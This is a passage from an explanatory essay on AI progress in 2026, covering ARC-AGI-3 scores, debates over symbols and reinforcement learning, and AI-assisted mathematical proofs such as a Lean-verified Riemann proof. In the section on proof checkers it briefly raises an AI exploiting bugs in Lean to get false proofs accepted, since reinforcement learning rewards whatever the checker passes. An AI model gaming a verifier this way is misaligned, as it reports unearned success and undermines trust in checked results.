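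Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. An AI that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. If it needed twice as many actions as people on those levels, it would score 10%.

Models' scores rose from almost zero to perfect in eight months. The table combines figures from ARC Prize with those in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a report on the competition's results. In the standard test, a model keeps only the notes it writes, while in the other test it uses the memory features its developer built.

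| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard test | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

On average, GPT-6 Astra used 52% fewer actions per level than a person. This surprised the test's designers at ARC Prize, who had expected even an AI able to finish the games to need many more. Once a leading model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

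Critics disagreed about which of Astra's scores to believe. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributed the higher score to the software around the model, called a harness. That is a serious concern when engineers write the harness for particular games. In early tests, one such harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. The memory features in the table are different because they contain no hints about the games and only preserve the model's own work. But ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should also be able to pass the standard test, and no model has yet.

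A more basic objection is that the score counts only actions. A model can think for any length of time between moves without losing points. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried and $5 more for each one they completed. Electricity for a human brain would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. Astra is therefore still extremely wasteful by Sutton's standard, even though it needs remarkably little experience of a new game by Chollet's.

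The score also doesn't account for what a model learned before the test, although Chollet's definition of intelligence does. A developer could generate millions of similar games and train a model on them, leaving it little to work out during the test. The foundation believes something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, whether deliberately or not. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 correctly named the colours that ARC uses for each number without being told them. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately unlike the public ones, which makes such preparation harder, but outsiders can't check what the leading models were trained on.

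It is also unclear whether learning this efficiently requires first training on trillions of words. One result from the 2026 competition suggests that so much text isn't always necessary. Faisal reports that a network with just 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, the previous set of puzzles.

### Neural networks and symbols

Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks learn patterns but are bad at learning rules. One of his early examples is a network trained to copy binary numbers that all end in 0. A person who sees 0110 → 0110 and 1010 → 1010 will copy 1111 correctly, but the network outputs 1110.

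This happens because gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to its input. In training, the last digit was always 0, so the parameter connecting it to the output never changed, and the network learned to end every answer in 0. A person uses a rule with a variable, "whatever x is, write x", which works for digits they have never seen in that position. Marcus concludes that AI needs such variables, along with explicit rules and structured records of facts. He wants hybrid systems, often called neurosymbolic, in which a network handles perception and pattern recognition and a symbolic program handles exact reasoning.

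Today's language models can copy 1111, partly because a transformer uses the same parameters at every position in a text. For harder tasks with exact answers, they can write and run a program. The reply to Marcus is that the hybrid he wants already exists, and that the model assembles it when a task requires it.

When ARC Prize let Astra run code on ARC-AGI-3, for example, Astra wrote its own tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find paths, then added one for combat and another to predict where the patrols would go, and checked the predictions against what it saw. Schema, a harness from the company Impossible Research, requires models to work this way. The model has to write the game's rules as a program, test them against what has happened so far, and plan by running the program. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve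 ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35%. The public games are easier than the private ones, and the team replayed games with low scores and kept the better result, but the increase is too large for this to explain all of it.

Marcus can fairly count this as support. He has pointed out that the Riemann proof relied on the symbolic proof checker Lean, and he argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026) that few other fields have anything comparable. The two sides now agree that symbols help, but differ over where they should come from. Current methods are incomplete if engineers have to design the symbolic parts and build them in, but if a language model can write the parts it needs, tools are one more ordinary improvement.

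Astra's results favour the second view. It got a near-perfect score in its official runs, where ARC Prize gave it no code to run, though ARC Prize can't see what happens on OpenAI's servers. In its notes, Astra made up a compact algebra for each game. In one line, it wrote that it should extend one mechanism to length 3, retract another to 2 and shorten the first to 1. Astra was manipulating symbols even though nobody had built a symbolic module for it.

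The case for building symbols in may be stronger on cost and transparency. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe AlexNot, a program with no neural network that solves ARC-AGI-2 puzzles by searching for the shortest program that explains the examples. It got 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles right, for $0.000035 each, and people can read every step of its reasoning. When Case and Danger combined it with the neural system that had won in 2025, the pair scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, better than either alone. But GPT-6.2 scores 95.8% on ARC Prize's own test of similar puzzles, so symbolic methods are still far from competitive on ability.

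### A few more ideas

Hassabis and Sutskever are closer to the laboratories' mainstream. They both expect large neural networks to be central to general intelligence, but think some important ideas are still missing.

On Google DeepMind's podcast in December 2025, Hassabis said that the company put about half its effort into scaling and half into innovation, and that he expected AGI to need both. Continual learning and memory, two of the gaps he has named, now have partial solutions that engineers can add to an existing model, which makes his shorter recent forecast easier to understand.

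Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, a company that has said very little about its methods. In an interview with Patel in November 2025, he divided recent AI history into an age of research up to 2020, an age of scaling until 2025, and a new age of research with much bigger computers. He later added that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that something important would still be missing.

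Sutskever thinks the missing thing is generalisation. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He thinks today's models are a more extreme version of the first student, because companies train them on every contest problem they can find and then generate more.

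Sutskever mentioned one idea, a better value function, which is a network that estimates partway through a task how well it is going. The training method used for R1-Zero scores an answer only once it is finished. If the model follows a hopeless approach for 9,000 tokens, all 9,000 get the same low score. A good value function would detect the problem after the first 1,000, and the model could learn from that point what to avoid. Sutskever suspects that emotions do this for people, and he mentioned a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but took hours to decide which socks to wear. The critic in LeCun's architecture serves a similar purpose, so the two agree that a system needs such a component, though they disagree about the architecture around it.

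Sutskever thought a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. He said he had ideas about how to build one but couldn't discuss them, which makes his position hard to evaluate. His observation about generalisation has held up only in part. ARC-AGI-3 was designed to reward quick learning over practice, and the models of late 2026 do extremely well on it.

Other researchers say originality is missing. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind says current models can't make the intellectual "leap" to a truly new idea, Imperatrice (2026) reports in *« Les IA ne savent pas sauter »*. Hassabis has proposed testing for a similar ability by seeing whether a model that knows only the science of 1910 could discover general relativity. ARC Prize is working on a more practical test. Faisal reports that it plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas instead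 of applying known ones.

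## Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Whether current methods can produce new ideas depends partly on what reinforcement learning (RL) does to a pretrained model. RL may teach the model to do things it couldn't do before, or it may only make the model give its best existing answers more often. If it only does the latter, pretraining limits how skilled RL can make the model. More RL would then stop adding skill at some point, contrary to what Amodei expects, however many practice environments companies build.

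### What the training objective rewards

Suppose a pretrained model gives answer y with probability p₀(y), and r(y) is the reward for that answer. The usual objective of RL fine-tuning is to find new probabilities p(y) that maximise

J(p) = Σ p(y) r(y) − b Σ p(y) log[p(y) / p₀(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the divergence from the starting model, which is zero when the probabilities equal p₀ and grows as they move away from it. The number b sets how heavily training penalises this divergence.

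*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof of which p is best. Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

J(p) = −b Σ p(y) log[p(y) / (p₀(y) exp(r(y)/b))]

Now define p*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/b) / Z, where Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this gives

J(p) = b log Z − b Σ p(y) log[p(y) / p*(y)]

The first term doesn't depend on p. The sum in the second term is another divergence, so it is never negative and is zero only if p equals p*. The best model is therefore p*, which is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r(y)/b) and then rescaled. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats p₀ as a prior belief and the reward as evidence. The formula also makes the trained model a kind of energy-based model.

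Here is an example with three possible answers and b = 0.5:

| Answer | p₀ | Reward | exp(r/b) | Product | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 24% |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 7.39 | 1.48 | 51% |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 7.39 | 0.74 | 25% |

The model is now right 76% of the time, up from 30%. But B is still twice as likely as C, because both earned the same reward.

An answer that started with a probability of zero would stay at zero. If a fourth correct answer had started at one in a billion, its probability would now be about 2.5 in a billion. These results are the mathematical basis for the claim that RL can't go beyond pretraining.

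### Why the formula is a weak limit

A language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so it has some chance of producing any answer even before reinforcement learning. A Go program that picks at random among 200 legal moves, 100 times in a row, has a chance of about 1 in 10²³⁰ of playing any particular winning sequence. AlphaZero likewise had some chance of playing its best games before any training, but it still learned to play better through training.

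A small b also allows large jumps in an answer's probability. With b = 0.05, the multiplier for a correct answer is about 485 million, enough to raise a one-in-a-billion answer to 33% if no other answer is correct. Some researchers drop the penalty entirely. The more serious obstacle is that the model has to produce a correct answer before training can reward it. In sixteen attempts at a problem, the chance of producing a one-in-a-billion answer is about 16 in a billion.

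Repeated rounds of training help once the model has some success. If the trained model becomes the new p₀ and training starts again with b = 0.5, each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 7.39, so a probability that starts at one in a million passes 50% after seven rounds.

Training on more problems gives a model more chances to find a rare trick for the first time. If a trick works on 50,000 different problems but has only a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in any attempt, sixteen attempts at each problem make 800,000 attempts in total, and a 55% chance of finding the trick at least once. Because the model uses the same parameters for every problem, that one success can make the trick more likely on the others too.

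Long chains of reasoning weaken the limit further. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a problem with five steps, each of which the model gets right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model solves the whole problem 0.3⁵ = 0.24% of the time. If RL on single steps raises each to 70%, it solves the problem 0.7⁵ = 17% of the time. Training has only improved steps the model could already do, but the model now solves problems it almost never solved before.

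The team tested this by training models on single operations in four artificial algebra systems and giving them problems with two to five operations. The product of the single-step success rates predicted success on whole problems well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. But some individual skills got worse because training maximised the average reward.

### Pretrained models catch up with enough attempts

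The best-known evidence that RL adds little comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025). In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, they compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and questions about images. Most were versions of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, for k up to 1,024.

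If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose it solves an easy problem 20% of the time and a hard one 2% of the time, and RL changes these rates to 80% and 0.1%. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 11% to 40%. With 128 attempts, both versions are almost certain to solve the easy problem, but the original model solves the hard one with probability 1 − 0.98¹²⁸ = 92%, and the trained model with probability 1 − 0.999¹²⁸ = 12%. The average is then 96% for the original model and 56% for the trained one.

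Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal in all three fields. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, a pretrained 32-billion-parameter model scored about 9 points higher than its RL-trained version at k = 128. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once before RL and 19 afterwards. It had already solved all 19 of those before RL.

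They also followed one model through training on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Part of the later decline may be overfitting. In the last 150 steps, pass@1 rose by 9 points on the training problems but by only 1 on the test problems. The reversal did not appear at step 150 on an easier set of problems, where the model scored 97.2% at k = 256, slightly above the original's 96.2%.

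A high score at large k can also come from guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems, those with a success rate below 5%. The pretrained model had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the RL-trained model for four of the six. The programming results are also hard to explain by luck, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

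The reversal is strong evidence that ordinary RL on small models mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found the same crossover by k = 64 in a tiny replication with a newer Qwen model and 30 problems. But the formula above doesn't explain why a trained model would fail on problems it could solve before training. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proves that at the optimum for a right-or-wrong reward, every correct answer to a problem becomes more likely by the same factor, so pass@k can't fall. Real training, however, works from limited samples and changes parameters that many problems share, so improving at one problem can make the model worse at another. Better training might avoid these losses.

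The networks can also learn more than RL teaches them. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions outperformed the pretrained model at every k. Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model in two ways on the same problems. Fine-tuning on worked solutions raised pass@256 on Minerva from 63% to 67%, whereas RL lowered it to 55%.

### Longer training

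One reply is that most RL runs are too short. For ProRL, in 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for an unusually long time, periodically replacing p₀ with the current model, as in the repeated rounds described above. They reported that this expanded the range of problems the model could solve, especially among puzzles the original model did badly on.

Four of ProRL's creators then joined Wu and colleagues to test it with up to 16,384 attempts per question. The results varied widely between puzzles:

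| Puzzle | Before RL, one attempt | ProRL, one attempt | Most attempts | Before RL, most attempts | ProRL, most attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring, hard | 12% | 96% | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| Boxnet | 2% | 10% | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
| Leg counting | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

(In graph colouring, the model has to give each point a colour so that no two connected points match.)

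Out of 3,404 questions in mathematics, programming, science and other subjects, a later version of ProRL solved 48 that the original model never solved and failed to solve 175 that the original model had solved. The original model often wrote correct answers in a format the checking program didn't accept. Wu and colleagues corrected for this, but earlier comparisons may have counted better formatting as better reasoning.

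The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than ProRL first made. Longer training enabled the model to solve some new problems but made it unable to solve a larger number that it could solve before. Many of the remaining problems became much easier, which this count doesn't show. On the 20-point graphs, the original model needed thousands of attempts to do what the ProRL model usually did in one, so the original would be useless for this task without a program to pick out the correct answer.

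### Problems the model never solved

A more direct test uses problems that a model fails every time. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted an old computer game in which players build machines that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for it, so no model could have seen a solution in pretraining. In one family of problems, the program must accept a tape only if it contains a certain pattern of colours.

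Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each, so its true success rate was probably below one in 4,000. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because every attempt earned zero reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. This raised the success rate above zero but still below 1%, and they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate barely changed for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly, and the model ended up solving essentially every test problem.

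This result refutes the strong claim that RL can't teach a model to do what it practically never did before. But it depended heavily on a reward that gave partial credit for failures that were close to success, and many real tasks offer nothing like it. In separate experiments with programs that simulate bouncing balls, RL-trained models could apply their new skills to harder versions and combinations of familiar problems, but they usually failed when a problem needed a different strategy.

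Reinforcement learning may fail to teach a model to solve a problem even when training rewards some of the model's correct answers. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes problems where this happened.

### Combining skills

New abilities often combine old ones, and several studies have tested whether RL can teach models to combine them. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model 25 functions that change a string of letters, each with a meaningless name such as func_16. In a three-function problem, the model might have to remove the vowels from "tiger", reverse the result and double each letter, which gives "rrggtt".

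They then used RL on problems that combined two functions, rewarding only the final answer, and tested the model on functions that had not appeared in this second stage. Accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on three-function problems and from 1% to 15% on four-function problems, although this RL stage had used only two-function problems. RL on single functions left accuracy on both kinds of problem close to zero. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions to the two-function problems did too, never raising accuracy on three-function problems above 2.6%.

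On five-function problems, pass@k also followed the opposite pattern from the one Yue and colleagues found. The RL-trained model's lead grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. The lead shrank on one- and two-function problems, which the original model could already solve with enough attempts. Yuan and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found no new skills because they used problems the pretrained models could already solve, so RL training did little to encourage new ones.

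The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target, such as 99 from 95, 14 and 18. A model that already knew the basic arithmetic solved 17% of three-number problems before the string training and 35% after it. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown itself. The models could then handle more numbers and new arrangements of the calculation, but deeply nested calculations remained difficult.

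Other studies differ on how much help RL needs to teach models to combine skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models practised two mathematical skills separately and usually failed on problems that needed both. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL on chains of three to five problems worked only if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part examples. The apparent conflict with Yuan and colleagues may arise because they started RL with pairs, which their model could sometimes solve. Models that start with longer chains may get too few rewards to learn from.

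Practice on combinations seems to work outside toy problems. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models were trained on pairs of mathematics problems, joined so that the answer to the first became a number in the second. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after ordinary RL. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%.

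In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) give the clearest account of how new procedures form. They pretrained a transformer from scratch on chains of simple symbol-rewriting steps, so they knew everything in its training data and could check each step it wrote. They then trained it with RL, rewarding only correct final answers.

At first, reinforcement learning only made the model more reliable at single steps. Later the model began to merge several steps into one, as a person practised in algebra goes straight from 3(x + 2) = 12 to x = 2. It reused the valid shortcuts until they became a stable set of methods. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers also encouraged shortcuts, but many of them were invalid. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved new problems that the original rarely solved, even with many more attempts.

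The same thing happened with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logical circuits. After RL, it found valid compressed solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before RL. Some of its shortcuts also worked on a type of problem that it had never been required to solve in training. But such strategies appeared only if pretraining had supplied procedures that RL could compress. Pretraining therefore limits which procedures are available to RL much more than it limits what RL can build from them.

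### What small models can show about large ones

Most of the models in these experiments have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest language models. If RL can build a new procedure in a 4-billion-parameter model, that is enough to disprove the claim that RL can never do so. But results from small models don't show how often this happens in the leading systems, which get far more RL, on many more kinds of task, with tools and long series of actions. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current training methods and suggest that larger-scale RL and repeated interaction with an environment might do better.

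A larger pretrained model should produce more initial successes for RL to build on. It may also lose fewer of its existing abilities during RL. In tests by Wu and colleagues, ProRL failed on about 7% of the questions that its original model could solve, while a 14-billion-parameter model lost about 1%. The two models were trained differently and the larger one was tested on fewer questions, so size may not explain the difference.

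The developers of the strongest models don't release the pretrained versions, so outsiders can't run the same test on them. The developers could run it themselves by taking problems that a finished model solves reliably and giving the pretrained version thousands of attempts at each, with the same tools and the same amount of text per attempt. The new mathematical proofs of 2026 are more impressive than any puzzle in these studies, but without this comparison it is hard to say how much of the ability behind them came from RL.

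Nearly all this research also uses tasks that a program can check. A review, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), cites evidence that reasoning learned from rewards on such tasks helps much less with general questions than with checkable ones. A model could therefore keep gaining new abilities in mathematics and programming while its judgement in other fields improves little beyond its level after pretraining.

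## What AI's results in mathematics show, and whether they carry over

An open mathematical problem is a good test of whether language models can go beyond their training data. Nobody has written down a solution, so a model can't have memorised it, and experts or a computer can check every step of a proposed solution.

Models began to pass this test regularly in 2026. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, begin their account in May, when AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. In September OpenAI released a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 more open problems, and on 20 November Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

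### How many problems fell

In mid-2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind made headlines by reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. By early December 2026, AI systems and people relying heavily on them had solved dozens of open problems within a few months (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*).

Counterexamples made up only 21% of OpenAI's October results, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). This counts against the suspicion that AI mainly finds counterexamples. A model can disprove a claim about all whole numbers by finding one number that breaks it, perhaps by trying a huge number of candidates, whereas a proof has to cover infinitely many cases.

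A company can also make its model look good by choosing which solutions to publicise, so it matters how important the problems were and how often the model failed. Leech and colleagues report that the October results include 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems rank as the most important in mathematics. OpenAI said that the papers fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%. The model had tried about 4,000 problems that professional mathematicians had left open, so it fully solved roughly 6% of them. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing.

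### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Near a large number n, about one number in ln(n) is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these chances gives an estimate of 78,628 primes below one million, which is 130 more than the true count of 78,498. In the version Aaronson (2026) explains in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the hypothesis is that the error up to n never grows much faster than √n, which is 1,000 when n is one million.

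In October OpenAI's model had proved a weaker limit of roughly n^(7/8). There are about 10³⁸ primes up to n = 10⁴⁰. The October result limits the error in estimating that count to around 10³⁵, and the Riemann hypothesis would limit it to around 10²⁰.

Alpöge directed the work. In his announcement, he says he had the idea of combining two methods from a simplified setting and guided Claude to the right place to apply them. He says Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

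The proof is based on one by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, who worked on a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov's method uses multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial is zero at the same point. For example, (x − 1)³ is zero three times at x = 1. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros counted this way, so if it has five at every point of interest, there can be at most 20 such points, and the limit is lower if the multiplicity is higher.

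Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Mathematicians find multiplicity by taking derivatives, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number such as 7. Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a long chain of constructions called theta lifts. Alpöge singles out as astonishing Claude's suggestion that the chain should have length √X for a sum of length X.

His timeline of the discovery starts with a related OpenAI result on 6 October and ends on 16 November, less than six weeks later. Mowshowitz reports that a week before the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus still expected a solution around 2035. The result matters because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a test for AI, so Anthropic can't be accused of finding an easy problem and declaring it important afterwards.

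### Who checked it, and who can read it

Alpöge released the proof as code for the proof checker Lean. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified that the proof was correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two separate tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis and not an easier one, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof.

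In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes his own checks of the proof at the University of Waterloo. He scanned all 175,187 files for hidden assumptions and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The proof also covers a broader statement, the generalised Riemann hypothesis for a family of related functions.

A proof can be correct but unreadable. Alpöge published no paper in ordinary mathematical language, saying one would run to more than 250,000 pages. He later admitted that this figure was a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. He also guessed that most of those pages were unnecessary.

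He was right. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original 17 million. Rubinstein's tests confirmed that it proves exactly the same theorems. A second edition, meant for readers, has 300,000 lines.

An explanation for mathematicians is further off. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with help from three AI systems. It shows that the hypothesis follows from one central inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements, none of which it fully proves. Aaronson expects that human mathematicians will need years to reconstruct the ideas. Forshaw (2026) reports in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* that the Clay Mathematics Institute, whose prize rules predate modern AI, had not decided by early December whether to pay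 out.

### Why proof checkers suit current methods

A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even shows how Lean checks a model's work. A number is even if it equals k + k for some whole number k. The model can write the two even numbers as a = x + x and b = y + y, and then has to supply a k for which a + b = k + k. Lean works through the algebra and accepts x + y, but it rejects x × y because the equation can fail. If x = 2 and y = 3, for example, then a + b is 4 + 6 = 10, but k + k is 6 + 6 = 12.

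This gives developers a verifiable reward, as does the program that checks whether the answer to a sum is 399. Lean's check is better because it covers the reasoning itself, whereas a model can get 399 by faulty reasoning and still earn the reward.

A checker is also valuable when the model is in use. Suppose a model solves a hard problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If one of 1,000 attempts is correct, Lean accepts it and rejects the other 999. A human or AI judge who accepts every correct answer and only 1% of wrong ones would accept the correct answer and about ten wrong ones. If developers used this judge's verdicts as rewards, about ten out of eleven rewarded answers would be wrong. With an exact checker, a high pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct) is therefore nearly as useful as a high success rate on a single attempt, though the extra attempts take more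 computation.

Checking each step separately helps even more with long proofs. If a proof has 20 intermediate steps, called lemmas, and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, it would get them all right in about one of every 10²⁰ attempts at the whole proof. If Lean checks each lemma separately, the model needs only about 200 attempts at single lemmas. It still has to choose lemmas that lead to the theorem, which is often the hardest part. According to the link site backlist, Google DeepMind has solved open Erdős problems with an automated search of this general kind for a few hundred dollars each.

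Checkers also have weaknesses. Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. When Leech and colleagues wrote about the October release, nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems. Aaronson adds that past bugs in Lean let through proofs that 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such flaws. Reinforcement learning makes this a real danger because it rewards anything the checker accepts. For the Riemann proof, the Lean community addressed this danger by using two checkers that come with formal proofs of their reliability.

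Even so, Aaronson noted in November that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed to be retracted, while several without one had.

### Marcus's objections

Gary Marcus calls the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but thinks people have misread it. He first argues that a brilliant mathematician guided the AI's work for months, and that current AI could not have produced the proof without such guidance.

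Alpöge's own account supports the first half of this. The objection is harder to apply to the rest of the year's results. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that a single AI agent working from a single prompt produced almost all of its 372 results. Outsiders can check only part of this claim, because OpenAI published the prompts for just ten proofs. The weaker result on prime numbers, the most impressive of the set, came from a different procedure that OpenAI hasn't fully described. So human direction may still matter for the hardest problems, but models have solved many serious ones with little of it.

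Marcus also points out that the proof relied on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds or perhaps thousands of people built over several years. Building something similar for another field would take a lot of work. But only 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete Lean proof. The model had evidently worked out the others, more than 200, as arguments in ordinary mathematical prose. In the first few days OpenAI withdrew three papers and repaired fourteen. More errors may turn up, but the model could clearly do research-level mathematics without Lean checking every line.

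His most important objection is that success depended on checking answers, which is easy in mathematics and hard elsewhere. The October results only partly address this. A model may not need a checker while solving a problem, but it may have become good at mathematics because its developers could check millions of practice answers. If so, the same skill might not develop in fields where answers are hard to check.

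Marcus compares the proof to the 1997 victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, a feat of brute force that led to little else. The comparison seems flawed because Deep Blue could only play chess, while OpenAI's model solved problems across most areas of mathematics and Claude is also used to write software. Marcus could still be right that the practical consequences will be small. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though they deeply impressed him. He expects uses to follow once people understand the new ideas.

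### Proofs that nobody understands

De Toffoli and Duede object to calling the result a proof. They think a proof should be something that mathematicians can understand and share. A reader who follows a traditional proof can see why the theorem is true without taking anyone's word for it, whereas someone who accepts the Riemann hypothesis because Lean verified 17 million lines is trusting software.

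The mathematician David Bessis made a related point months earlier in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), where he quotes the Fields medalist William Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves."

These are good reasons for mathematicians to be dissatisfied, but they concern the purpose of mathematics and don't bear directly on what a model can do. Whoever wrote the proof had to find a new chain of reasoning, which is valid whether or not a person can follow it.

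Whether a model can explain what it has found matters for general intelligence, because a scientist who can't teach their discoveries to anyone lacks a useful ability. The evidence so far is mixed. Claude helped shorten the proof more than two-hundredfold within five days, which suggests that models can separate what matters in an argument from what doesn't. But Rubinstein's guide, which he wrote with the help of Claude and two competing systems, still has large gaps. A better test will come when mathematicians try to use the method on other problems.

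### Old ideas in new places

Some sceptics accept that models solve new problems but say they only recombine existing ideas. Reactions to the October release give this view some support. The mathematician Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a curved space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. He found it in the solutions to two of OpenAI's problems that he says "could not be farther apart", according to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). According to the October paper on prime numbers, its main contribution is to make two existing methods work together, though it also introduces a new technique for filtering primes.

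Even so, Sauer was stunned and called the solutions "deeply creative". He also mentioned the common saying that mathematicians reuse the same few tricks. If recombination doesn't count as originality, very little human mathematics is original either.

The year's results don't settle the harder question of whether a model can invent a basic concept that its training data lack. This is the abstraction barrier that worries Lerchner. The substitute for multiplicity in the Riemann proof may be such a concept, but too few people understand it yet to tell. Researchers could adapt Hassabis's test by training a model only on mathematics from before 1820 and asking it why no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois invented an early form of group theory to explain this, and a model that did the same would have passed the barrier.

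### Designing proteins

Biology is a useful next test because its results can be checked, but the checks are slow and expensive. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (24 November 2026) describes how the company's general-purpose models designed new proteins, which biologists usually do with specialised AI models such as RFdiffusion.

The main experiment concerned minibinders, very small proteins that attach to a chosen spot on a larger one. It had three stages:

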